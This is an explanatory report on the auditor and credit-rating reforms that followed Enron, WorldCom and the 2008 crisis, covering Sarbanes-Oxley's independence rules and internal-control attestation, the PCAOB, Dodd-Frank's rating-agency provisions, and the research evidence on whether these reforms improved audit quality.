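# Auditor and credit-rating reforms after Enron and the 2008 crisis: what Sarbanes-Oxley, the PCAOB and Dodd-Frank changed

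## What auditors and rating agencies do, how they failed, and how their work is measured

Auditors and credit rating agencies are private firms that assess other organizations' finances. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are sound. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Both are called gatekeepers because investors and regulators rely on their approval. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules mainly for auditors. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, one part of which changed the rules for rating agencies.

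### Audit opinions and credit ratings

Federal law has required companies listed on US exchanges to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years, according to *Why Audits Matter* (2025), published by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB has overseen these companies' auditors since Sarbanes-Oxley created it. A company's managers write the accounts, and an outside accounting firm tests them and signs a short report. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes what the report must contain. In a clean report, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor.

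An audit provides less assurance than many readers assume. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" and examines evidence "on a test basis", so most transactions go unchecked. An auditor who has substantial doubt that the company will last another year must add a paragraph saying so, known as a going-concern opinion.

Credit ratings are forward-looking. They rank the relative credit risk of borrowers and bonds, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*. They are not guarantees (AAA securities sometimes default), and they don't assess whether a price is fair. The scale typically runs from AAA down to D, for default, and grades of BBB- or better count as "investment grade". The SEC registers agencies as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs) and examines them, but by law it cannot regulate their methods or the substance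 of their ratings. John Moody sold the first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909. Moody's, S&P and Fitch now hold more than 95% of the market, according to *Credit Ratings* (2021).

The issuer, meaning the company or other entity that sells the securities, usually pays both its auditor and the agency that rates it. This is partly because investors can read audit reports and most ratings for free, so few would pay for them. Issuers have more reason to pay, since the law requires the audit and a good rating lowers their borrowing costs. An auditor also needs access to the books, which only the company can give. But this arrangement lets the issuer, which has the most to lose from a bad assessment, choose who assesses it and replace them later. The SEC warns that a rating agency may rate too generously to keep a client. Some agencies sell subscriptions to investors instead, but investors have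 interests too, since a fund that already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high.

### Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company that was then the seventh-largest public company in the United States, declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had moved losses and debts into partnerships, some of which its own chief financial officer ran. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) describes one group of deals, the Raptors, in which Enron claimed to have hedged its investments with separate entities that would cover any losses. But the entities' main asset was a claim on Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. An internal inquiry found that such transactions had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites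 Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also helped design the Raptors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Senate investigators found that people at Andersen voiced misgivings about Enron's accounting among themselves but went along with it. Enron's directors said Andersen had never told them of those concerns, but the investigators concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his oversight role on the account at Enron's request. A senator later asked the former chairman of Enron's audit committee whether he had ever heard an auditor admit to being too close to management. He said he had not, and added, "They would not last very long if they did that." Andersen disputed the internal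 inquiry's criticism, and one of its managing partners called the inquiry a "self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's leadership (CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002).

WorldCom, a telecommunications company and another Andersen client, committed a cruder fraud. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation*, which a committee of its board commissioned, counts $9.25 billion of improper entries between 1999 and early 2002. The best-known trick was to book everyday expenses as investments, which kept them from reducing current profit. Staff did this with $3.5 billion of the fees WorldCom paid to use other carriers' lines.

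The investigators found no evidence that Andersen knew about the fraud at WorldCom. Andersen relied on WorldCom's internal controls without testing them properly, and it missed hundreds of huge round-number entries that had no support, including one for exactly $560,000,000. WorldCom's staff refused to give Andersen access to the computerized ledger and altered documents before handing them over. Andersen did not tell the audit committee about this obstruction. It privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but judged the risk of fraud to be moderate at most. The investigators' account may be incomplete, because Andersen's staff refused to speak to them and they saw only some of Andersen's papers.

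WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*, and President George W. Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley nine days later. In June, a jury had already convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction for telling employees to destroy Enron documents. The verdict "effectively destroyed the firm", according to Accounting Today's *Andersen Conviction Reversed*. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the jury instructions were faulty.

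### The mortgage ratings of 2007–2008

The rating agencies' failure centered on structured securities. A bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer absorbs the first losses, so the top layer can look very safe even when many of the loans are weak. But the top layer's safety depends on the loans not failing together, and a nationwide fall in house prices makes them fail together.

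According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the agencies gave many of these securities AAA ratings during the housing boom and later downgraded them, often to below investment grade. Critics blame the issuer-pays model. The agencies' defenders answer that respected market observers also expected house prices to rise. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which reportedly held up much better, so the issuer-pays model cannot be the whole explanation.

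### The two statutes

| Reform | Statute and section | Year |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline auditors | Sarbanes-Oxley 101–105 | 2002 |
| Limits on consulting and other non-audit services for audit clients | Sarbanes-Oxley 201 | 2002 |
| Rotation of audit partners | Sarbanes-Oxley 203 | 2002 |
| Study of rotating whole audit firms | Sarbanes-Oxley 207 | 2002 |
| Independent audit committees that hire and oversee the auditor | Sarbanes-Oxley 301 | 2002 |
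| Management assessment of internal controls, and auditor attestation | Sarbanes-Oxley 404(a) and 404(b) | 2002 |
| Exemption of smaller companies from 404(b) | Dodd-Frank 989G | 2010 |
| Rewards for people who report securities fraud | Dodd-Frank 922 | 2010 |
| Stricter SEC oversight of rating agencies | Dodd-Frank 932 | 2010 |
| Easier lawsuits against rating agencies | Dodd-Frank 933 | 2010 |
| Removal of credit ratings from federal rules | Dodd-Frank 939A | 2010 |
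| Study of having a neutral body assign rating agencies | Dodd-Frank 939F | 2010 |

### Finding an error and reporting it

Andersen's two audits went wrong at different points. At WorldCom it apparently never found the false entries. At Enron its people had doubts and signed anyway. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, had separated these two steps twenty years earlier. She defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out:

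audit quality = P(auditor finds the error) × P(auditor reports it, once found)

Suppose an auditor finds 60% of serious errors and reports half of those it finds. Audit quality is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and seven in ten serious errors reach investors uncorrected. PCAOB inspections and the attestation of internal controls aim mainly to raise the discovery rate, by making auditors test more. If that rate rises to 0.8, quality rises to 0.40. Consulting limits, partner rotation and independent audit committees aim mainly to raise the reporting rate, by giving auditors less to lose if they displease managers. If that rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while discovery stays at 0.6, quality rises to 0.42.

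Because the two factors are multiplied, a weakness in one reduces the benefit of improving the other. If an auditor fears losing the client and reports only one in ten of the errors it finds, the same rise in discovery from 0.6 to 0.8 raises quality only from 0.06 to 0.08. A reform can also raise one factor while lowering the other. A new audit team may be more willing to report errors but know the company less well. If its chance of discovery is 0.5 and its chance of reporting is 0.6, quality is again 0.30.

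The scheme loosely fits rating agencies, which have to judge risk correctly and then publish grades their clients may dislike. Tighter oversight of an agency's procedures is meant to improve its judgment, while having a neutral body assign the work would be meant to make agencies more willing to publish unwelcome grades. Taking ratings out of federal rules limits the damage when ratings are wrong, but is not meant to improve agencies' judgment or their willingness to publish. Whistleblower rewards offer a way to discover fraud without relying on auditors or rating agencies.

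DeAngelo used the definition to argue that large audit firms should do better audits, since they would lose more fees from other clients if they were caught covering for one. Andersen, a large firm, does not fit that argument well. The accounting scholars DeFond and Zhang later defined audit quality as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", as quoted in *Measuring Audit Quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng. This definition makes quality a matter of degree, so it suits accounts that follow the letter of the rules but still mislead.

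### The measures researchers use

Outsiders cannot observe either of DeAngelo's probabilities, so researchers use substitute measures. Errors that nobody finds stay hidden, as do errors that the auditor catches and the company fixes before publication.

The most direct measure of audit quality is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. A restatement shows that the auditor approved accounts containing errors. But restatements are uncommon and include only the errors that somebody later found, so their number can fall because accounts have become more accurate or because people are looking less for errors.

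Abnormal accruals are meant to catch manipulation that never leads to a restatement. Accruals are the gap between reported profit and the cash that operations brought in. A credit sale, for instance, adds to profit before the customer pays. To estimate what is normal, researchers fit an equation like this one to all companies in the same industry and year:

accruals / assets = b₁ × (1 / assets) + b₂ × (change in sales / assets) + b₃ × (property and equipment / assets) + b₄ × return on assets + residual

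The residual is the abnormal part of accruals, and it can pick up some of WorldCom's misstatements but not others. In 1999 and 2000 the company improperly released money it had set aside for bills, which raised profit by about $3.3 billion without adding cash, so accruals rose. When it later booked line fees as investments, the payments dropped out of both operating expenses and operating cash flow, so the gap between profit and cash barely moved.

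Going-concern opinions test an auditor's willingness to risk losing a client, because clients hate them and sometimes change auditors after receiving one. Material weaknesses are flaws in a company's internal controls serious enough that a significant error could slip through. They are evidence about the company, and about the auditor only if the auditor examined the controls. The last measure comes from PCAOB inspectors, who review a selection of finished audits and record what is now called a Part I.A deficiency when the auditor signed without enough evidence. It measures the quality of the audit itself, so inspectors can fault an audit even when the company's accounts were accurate.

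These measures can give very different results. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, counted 4,668 inspected audits by large US firms from 2009 to 2022, in figures published by the directors' association NACD. Inspectors found 1,451 of them deficient, about 31%. Only 37 of all the inspected audits, under 1%, led to a major restatement. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) also find, in *The State of Audit Quality*, that major restatements have been infrequent since 2007 and are becoming rarer. They put the market value lost around such disclosures at about 0.025% of the market's annual average. The absence of a restatement shows only that nobody has forced a correction, so the industry goes too far when it takes its own count as confirmation that 99% of the opinions were right.

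Daniel Aobdia tested the public measures against the inspectors' confidential results. An early version of his paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 inspected audits for fiscal years 2003 to 2012, of which 27% were deficient. With other company traits held constant, a restatement was associated with an 11.0-percentage-point higher probability of a deficiency. The probability was 6.6 points higher when a company reported a suspiciously small profit, which it might have stretched its accounts to reach, and 1.9 points higher for each standard deviation of abnormal accruals, in either direction.

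The result for going-concern opinions was the opposite of what was expected. When an auditor issued a warning and the company did not go bankrupt within the year, the audit was 16.3 percentage points more likely to have a deficiency. Aobdia suggests that some auditors rely on the warning to protect them from lawsuits and do less work, but he also says that failing companies may keep records that are hard to audit. The analysis used material weaknesses only as a control variable, so it did not test how well they measure audit quality.

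Together, the public measures did little to predict audit deficiencies. Aobdia scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Company traits alone scored 0.586, and adding the measures raised the score to 0.613. He estimates that the measures explain between 6% and 15% of deficiencies. The predictions may be weak partly because inspections cover only parts of each audit. Inspectors also deliberately choose riskier audits, but the results held after a statistical correction for this.

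*Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compares 15 academic measures of audit quality with PCAOB inspections and the audit firms' own internal reviews. Restatements, small profits and audit fees agreed with both, seven other measures agreed with one, and five agreed with neither. Finding that a reform had no effect on a single weak measure is therefore poor evidence that the reform did nothing, and results on restatements deserve more weight than results on going-concern opinions.

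### Separating a reform from everything else

Even a good measure cannot show on its own what caused a change. The usual tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule hit with the change in a similar group that it did not. Take an invented rule that covers only large companies. Before it, 10% of large companies restate their accounts each year; afterward, 6% do. Among exempt small companies the rate goes from 9% to 7%. The large companies improved by 4 points, but the small ones improved by 2 without the rule, so the estimated effect is:

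(6 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −2 percentage points

The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier years. Parallel movement then would support the assumption but not prove it.

Much of Sarbanes-Oxley applied to nearly all listed companies within a couple of years, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison. During the same period, Andersen was disappearing, share prices were falling and prosecutors were charging executives. If accounts improved after 2002, the law or any of these events could be the reason. Researchers have therefore had to look for differences in how the law applied, including cutoffs based on public float (the market value of shares in outside investors' hands), staggered starting dates, and foreign auditors whom US inspectors could not reach. These comparisons provide more convincing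 but narrower evidence, because an effect measured on small companies near a cutoff may be quite different from the effect on a company the size of Enron.

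## The independence rules of 2002: consulting limits, partner rotation and audit committees

Congress wrote the independence rules in Sarbanes-Oxley mainly to make auditors more willing to report the errors they find. The rules tightened existing limits. In November 2000, a year before Enron's bankruptcy, the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* had restricted the consulting that audit firms could sell to companies they audited, but with exceptions. For example, a firm could still design a client's financial software under certain conditions and do up to 40% of a larger client's internal audit work. The SEC also made companies publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Those figures led to a long argument among researchers about whether consulting corrupts audits.

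### What the rules require

Sarbanes-Oxley removed most of the exceptions. The provisions now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Section 201 bars a firm from selling eight kinds of non-audit services to a company while it audits that company:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- internal audit
- management or human resources functions
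- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list of banned services. The SEC wrote the detailed rules in 2003, in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*. According to a 2003 memo of the same name by the law firm Olshan, the rules rest on the idea that an auditor loses its independence if it manages the client, audits its own work or acts as the client's advocate. For instance, an auditor that had valued a client's buildings would later have to check its own figure.

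Tax advice and other services not on the banned list remain legal if the company's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves them in advance. The company must tell investors about the approval. Section 202 waives advance approval for small jobs only if the company did not recognize them as non-audit work when it hired the firm and the committee approves them before the audit ends. Fees for these jobs can't total more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, so its limit would have been $2.6 million.

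The SEC added a rule that an audit firm is not independent if one of its audit partners is paid for selling other services to a client whose audit that partner works on. None of these limits stops a firm from selling consulting to companies it does not audit.

Section 203 limits the lead partner, who runs the audit, and the reviewing partner, who checks it, to five years in a row. SEC rules then bar both from the account for five years and set a seven-year limit for other audit partners with a significant role. For lead partners, this tightened an existing requirement. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) reports that the accounting profession had required them to rotate since the 1970s. The norm was five years, but firms could extend it to seven, and a partner could return after two years away.

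Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The SEC extended the restriction to anyone at the company who oversees the preparation of its accounts, including directors. It exempted people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they were the lead or reviewing partner.

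In practice, the wait before an auditor can take a senior finance job at a client can be nearly two years, because a complete annual audit cycle has to pass first. In the SEC's example, an auditor last works on a company's audit on March 24, 2003. If that person takes a senior finance job there before March 11, 2005, the auditor's firm can no longer act as the company's independent auditor.

Section 301 moved the hiring decision to the audit committee, making it "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the auditor. Every member must be a director who takes no consulting or other fees from the company and has no affiliation with it. The company still pays the auditor, but the committee sets the amount and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

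Congress enforced the audit committee requirements through the stock exchanges, which may not list a company that fails to comply. The SEC adopted the necessary rule on April 1, 2003, according to *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees* by Feiman, Gordon and colleagues. The exchanges had until December 1 to get their own versions approved, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*.

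Section 204, a companion provision, addresses the complaint by Enron's directors that their auditors had kept silent. Auditors must now tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with managers and which one the auditors prefer.

The U.S. Code lists only one later amendment to these provisions, a 2010 correction to the spelling of two words. In 2020 the SEC loosened some details of its own rules, mainly for companies about to go public and for businesses under common ownership with an audit client.

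### Did consulting fees weaken audits?

The case against consulting is that a firm that earns as much from advising a client as from auditing it has twice as much to lose by falling out with the client's managers. A serious argument for consulting is that a team that has prepared a company's taxes or installed its ledger software knows where the figures come from and can pass that knowledge to the auditors. Researchers call this knowledge spillover.

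In DeAngelo's terms, consulting could raise the chance that an auditor finds an error but lower the chance that it reports one it has found. Audit quality is the product of the two. If discovery rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and reporting falls from 0.5 to 0.4, quality falls from 0.30 to 0.28. If reporting falls only to 0.45, quality rises to about 0.32. Theory alone therefore doesn't show whether a ban on consulting helps.

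*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) was among the first studies to use the newly published fees. It examined about 3,000 companies' disclosures from the first half of 2001 for signs that managers had manipulated profits. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet or barely beat analysts' forecasts. Both signs were weaker at companies with higher audit fees. Share prices also reacted slightly worse to disclosures of high non-audit fees. The paper appeared in the year Congress acted and remains the best-known evidence for the ban.

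Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, argued that the accruals result came from the way Frankel and colleagues had estimated normal accruals. Unusually profitable or unprofitable companies tend to have unusual accruals whoever audits them, and they may also buy more consulting. Once Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted for performance, the overall association between consulting and accruals disappeared. Consulting was still linked to accruals that reduced profit, which is not what one would expect if auditors were letting managers inflate their results. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no reliable link between consulting and beating forecasts.

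*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, which auditors decide directly. Among financially distressed companies, those paying high non-audit fees were about as likely as the others to receive such an opinion. The paper's explanation was that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than losing a consulting contract.

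*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used restatements, the more reliable measure, and fee data from the large audit firms covering years before companies had to disclose fees. The data also separated fees by type of service. Fees for financial-system design and internal audit, two services Congress had just banned, had no consistent association with restatements. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor restated less often, as the spillover argument would predict, while those that paid for a mixed category of other services restated more often.

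The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A going-concern opinion is about whether a client can survive, and an auditor could be strict about that but lenient about how the client books its revenue. Accruals reflect the client's business as much as the auditor's willingness to stand firm. The ratio of consulting to audit fees can also hide differences in how much an auditor depends on a client. A company that pays $100,000 for its audit and $100,000 for consulting has the same ratio as one that pays $10 million for each, but a large firm is likely to worry only about losing the second.

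None of these studies compared companies that a rule had forced to give up consulting with similar companies that kept it. Companies chose how much consulting to buy, and those that bought a lot were often merging, restructuring or growing quickly, all of which make accounts harder to get right. On balance, the evidence does not show that consulting generally corrupted audits before 2002. It also doesn't rule out harm in the cases that mattered most, since an average over thousands of companies is weak evidence about a client as important to its auditor as Enron.

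### Consulting after 2002

The rules changed what companies bought from their auditors. Non-audit services fell from roughly half of the fees listed US companies paid their auditors to roughly a fifth within a few years. Part of that drop began before the law, because fee disclosures had embarrassed some companies into buying those services from other firms, and part came from higher audit fees, which reduced the non-audit share of the total.

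The large firms had already been leaving consulting. Ernst & Young sold its consulting arm to Cap Gemini in 2000, KPMG floated its own in 2001, and PwC sold its consultants to IBM in 2002. Deloitte planned a separation but kept its practice. The other three later rebuilt theirs, this time selling mainly to companies they did not audit. PwC bought the strategy firm Booz & Company in 2014. For the year to June 2023, PwC's worldwide network reported about $23 billion of revenue from advisory work and about $19 billion from audits and other assurance. EY, as Ernst & Young is now called, spent much of 2022 preparing to split its auditors from most of its consultants but abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its US partners objected.

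Consulting for companies that a firm doesn't audit could still damage its audits, even though it gives the firm no reason to please a particular audit client. This could happen if the firm's leaders put their best people and money into consulting, or if they come to see every audit client as a consulting customer they can't have. *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality?* (Lisic, Myers, Pawlewicz and Seidel, 2019) found that before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits looked weaker at firms that earned more of their revenue from consulting. After the law, that association was gone.

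This is the most encouraging result for section 201, and it fits the idea that the harm from consulting comes from the audit client's own payments. But there were only a few large firms, and in the same years they came under PCAOB inspection and began auditing internal controls. Any of these changes could have ended the link.

Gipper and colleagues looked inside the firms and found that, between 2008 and 2014, a company's non-audit fees did not rise as its lead audit partner stayed longer. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but the fees should have gone up if partners had been using their growing familiarity with a client to sell it more services.

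### Partner rotation in China

Rotating partners involves the same trade-off between finding errors and reporting them. A partner who has dealt with the same managers for years may have grown fond of them, or may not want to admit that last year's audit missed something. A new partner has no past decisions to defend but may need years to learn a multinational's accounts.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang had access to data from China that US researchers lack. Chinese audit reports name the partners, and audit firms must tell the Ministry of Finance what profit each listed company had calculated before the audit. If the published profit differs, the auditor made the company correct something. These audit adjustments reveal errors that auditors caught before publication, which normally leave no public trace. The study covers 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business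 School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*

Engagement partners, who run the audits, were more likely to require an adjustment in their last year before a mandatory rotation, and their replacements were more likely to require one in their first year. The first-year increase fits the idea of a fresh look, but the last-year increase suggests a different benefit, because the old partner was still in charge. Zhang's explanation is that departing partners correct the accounts so that their successors won't find the problems and tell colleagues.

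An adjustment needs both an error and an auditor who insists on fixing it. The rise seems more likely to come from auditors insisting more often than from clients making more mistakes, because a company has no obvious reason to prepare worse accounts just before and just after its audit partner changes.

### Partner rotation in the United States

Researchers could not readily identify US audit partners until 2017, when disclosure of their names began. For *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found some of the names earlier, in letters between companies and the SEC that were occasionally copied to the audit partner. They compared companies whose partner had changed with companies whose partner had not. Misstatements were no more or less frequent after a rotation, but companies discovered and announced more restatements. These companies also set aside more against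 tax benefits they might not be able to use, which suggests that new partners pressed for more cautious estimates.

Companies may announce more corrections after a rotation, even though they make mistakes at the same rate as before, because new partners find old errors. For example, a new partner might notice a mistake that began three years earlier, and the company then announces a correction.

Gipper and colleagues had much better data. The PCAOB gave them confidential records from the six largest audit firms, covering 3,333 companies and 17,903 company-years between 2008 and 2014. Those companies made up 85% of the US market by value. The sample includes 3,852 changes of lead partner, and the five-year limit forced 2,385 of them, by CPA Practice Advisor's count. For each measure of audit quality, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

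audit quality measure = b × (partner's year on the account, from 1 to 5) + client and audit traits + client effect + year effect + audit-firm tenure effect + residual

The client effect is a constant for each company, so the equation compares each company with itself in other years. The audit-firm tenure effect separates the partner's time on the account from the firm's. If partners grow too close to their clients, audit quality should fall over the five years and recover when a new partner arrives.

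The partner's year on the account had no clear relation to accruals, later restatements of that year's accounts, going-concern opinions, reported weaknesses in internal controls or deficiencies found by inspectors. However, companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a rotation, as Laurion and colleagues also found. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, kept the same overall conclusion.

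Gipper and colleagues say their tests could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets, so a lack of data does not explain the null result. But that precision applies to accruals, which agree only weakly with what inspectors find. The inspection results cover about a tenth of the company-years and leave more room for doubt.

In one of the paper's side tests, the audit firms' own reviewers recorded a major problem in 8.8% of the audits they checked, and the rate rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points for each year that a partner stayed. That would add about 3 points from the first year to the fifth, a large increase relative to 8.8%. But the estimate could be due to chance (p = 0.093), and one result like this is unsurprising when so many measures are tested. The paper advises reading it cautiously.

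A more serious limit is that nearly every partner in the sample faced the same five-year rule, so the researchers could compare a partner's first year with the fifth, but not the fifth with the tenth. If partners work carefully because they know a successor will soon read their files, the rule could be improving their audits equally in all five years, and the comparison would not show it. Gipper and colleagues accept this and say their findings don't show that five years is the best limit or that mandatory rotation is justified. They say a longer term might have worked just as well.

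### Reconciling the rotation studies

The Chinese and American results conflict less than they seem to, because Lennox and his coauthors counted errors that auditors corrected before publication, while the American measures mostly pick up errors that survived the audit. If a new partner catches a problem that the old one would have caught a year later, it appears as an adjustment in the Chinese data but may not appear in the American data.

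The effect of rotation probably also depends on the setting. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a mandatory rotation, most of all in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. The study found no improvement where the law was better developed or a few large firms dominated. The United States has strong courts and an audit market dominated by four firms, so this evidence suggests that rotation would do little there, since auditors already have lawsuits and inspections to fear.

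American firms also ease the transition between partners. For large clients, they choose the next partner well before the handover, sometimes by two years, and the newcomer shadows the outgoing partner. In the PCAOB records, total partner hours at large clients rose in the last year of a term even as the outgoing partner's own hours fell. Shadowing preserves the team's knowledge of the company, but the partner who is supposed to bring a fresh view has already spent a year learning the old partner's approach. The rule also replaces only one or two people, and most of the staff could stay. The lead partner worked a median of 293 hours on an audit, about 4.5% of the total.

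Some of the older American studies had weaker data. In one, abnormal accruals fell as partners gained experience, but it had only 90 observations. Gipper and colleagues got a similar result from their much larger sample with a simple equation, but it disappeared when they controlled for more differences between clients. Other researchers could not see partners' names and assumed that every partner served a full five years, though PCAOB records show that 38% of partner changes came early.

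The length of the absence may also matter. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* (Firth, Rui and Wu, 2012) found that in China, where partners could return after two years, returning partners treated former clients more favorably when deciding whether to qualify an audit opinion. A partner who expects to return soon has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. The finding gives some support to the five-year absence the SEC requires, although large audit firms had asked for a shorter one.

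The American rule has cost little, at least for clients. Audit hours rise in the first year after a rotation as the new partner learns the company, but fees fall. Gipper and colleagues suggest that clients use the change to bargain, and the cut is more than twice as large in cities where audit firms compete hard. The firms then raise fees and reduce hours over the rest of the partner's term. Rotation seems to have the modest benefit of bringing old errors to light somewhat sooner, but nobody has shown that it makes new errors rarer in the United States.

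### Did independent directors change how auditors behave?

Section 301 is the hardest of these rules to test because it applied to nearly every listed company within about a year, and many large companies, including Enron, already had audit committees made up of outside directors. Researchers have therefore asked whether the committees really took over decisions about the auditor, mostly using interviews and indirect signs such as fees.

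Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors described audit committees as more active, expert and powerful than before the law, and more willing to hear about disagreements with managers. But many said management still drove decisions to hire and dismiss auditors. A committee that meets several times a year relies heavily on finance staff, who work with the auditors every week and know whether they want to keep them.

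Evidence from fee negotiations also suggests that chief financial officers influence the auditor's pay, which the statute requires the audit committee alone to set. In *Who's Really in Charge?*, Beck and Mauldin (2014) studied audit fees around the financial crisis, when companies were pressing their auditors for discounts. Fees fell more where the chief financial officer was powerful relative to the committee, and less where the committee was powerful.

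In *Management Influence on Auditor Selection and Subsequent Impairments of Auditor Independence*, Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler (2015) found that companies whose executives had once worked for an audit firm were more likely to appoint that firm, even though the audit committee was now responsible for the decision. They also found signs that such appointments weakened the auditor's independence. The one-year wait in section 206 does not apply to these cases because it covers only recent members of the audit team.

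Companies in accounting trouble still change auditors unusually often. The PCAOB's *Data Points* shows that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with a major restatement had reported a change of audit firm in the preceding year, against 11% of companies in general. The new firm may have found errors that the old one missed. Equally, someone may have wanted to replace the old firm because it had become difficult, or the old firm may have resigned. The figures do not show who made the decision.

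Better evidence comes from partners who left an account early. Enron got Andersen to move Carl Bass in 2001, and KPMG replaced its lead partner at Xerox after he challenged the company's aggressive accounting. (The SEC later brought a case against that partner over his earlier audits of Xerox, and he settled.) If managers were still regularly driving out strict partners, audits should look strong just before an early departure and weaker after it.

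Gipper and colleagues found 1,467 early partner departures between 2008 and 2014 and separated those with an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, from the rest. Before the unexplained departures, the clients' accounts were more likely to need restating, and PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find severe deficiencies in the audit. There was no such pattern before the ordinary departures, and the problems did not continue at a higher rate under the next partner in either group. Firms seem mostly to have removed partners who had done poor work. Some strict partners may also have lost their clients, but too few to affect the averages. Inspections may deserve as much credit for this as audit committees do, since a bad inspection result gave the firm its own reason to replace the partner.

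## Auditor attestation of internal controls and the small-company exemption

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley deals mainly with finding accounting errors, while Congress designed the independence rules to make auditors report the errors they find. Section 404(a) requires managers to examine each year the company's internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine it too. The auditor's examination, known as attestation, has probably drawn more complaints about cost than anything else in the law, and more than half of US public companies no longer need it.

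### What managers and auditors each do

A simple control might require a second employee to approve any manual ledger entry above $1 million after seeing its supporting documents. Under such a rule, whoever posted WorldCom's unsupported $560 million entry would have had to involve at least one other person.

Section 404(a) has managers work through roughly these steps each year:

1. They identify the accounts in which a serious error could occur, and how it might happen.
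2. They choose and document the controls that should prevent or catch it.
3. They test those controls, for instance by pulling a sample of large entries and looking for the second approval.
4. They judge how serious any flaws are, and whether any of them amounts to a material weakness.
5. They tell investors whether the controls were effective on the last day of the fiscal year. If there is even one material weakness, they cannot say yes.

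Under section 404(b), the auditor tests the controls again and gives its own opinion. The auditor must test both how a control is designed and how it operates, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In the ledger example, the auditor would ask whether $1 million is a sensible limit and whether the second employee is independent of the first, then check that the approvals happened. The same firm audits the controls and the accounts together. It can fail the controls and still approve the accounts if extra checking shows that the control weakness did not lead to a wrong figure.

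The auditor of an exempt company must still understand the company's internal controls well enough to plan the audit, and it must tell managers and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness it comes across. But it doesn't have to search for weaknesses or give investors an opinion on the controls, as it would in an attestation.

Managers and auditors almost never disagree publicly about whether a company's internal controls are effective. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption, mentions only two disagreements in its data on companies that published both reports. An auditor that finds a weakness tells managers before they publish, and they include it in their own report. Comparing the two reports therefore shows very little about what the auditor contributed. An SEC staff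 study in 2011 concluded that auditors' testing had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed.

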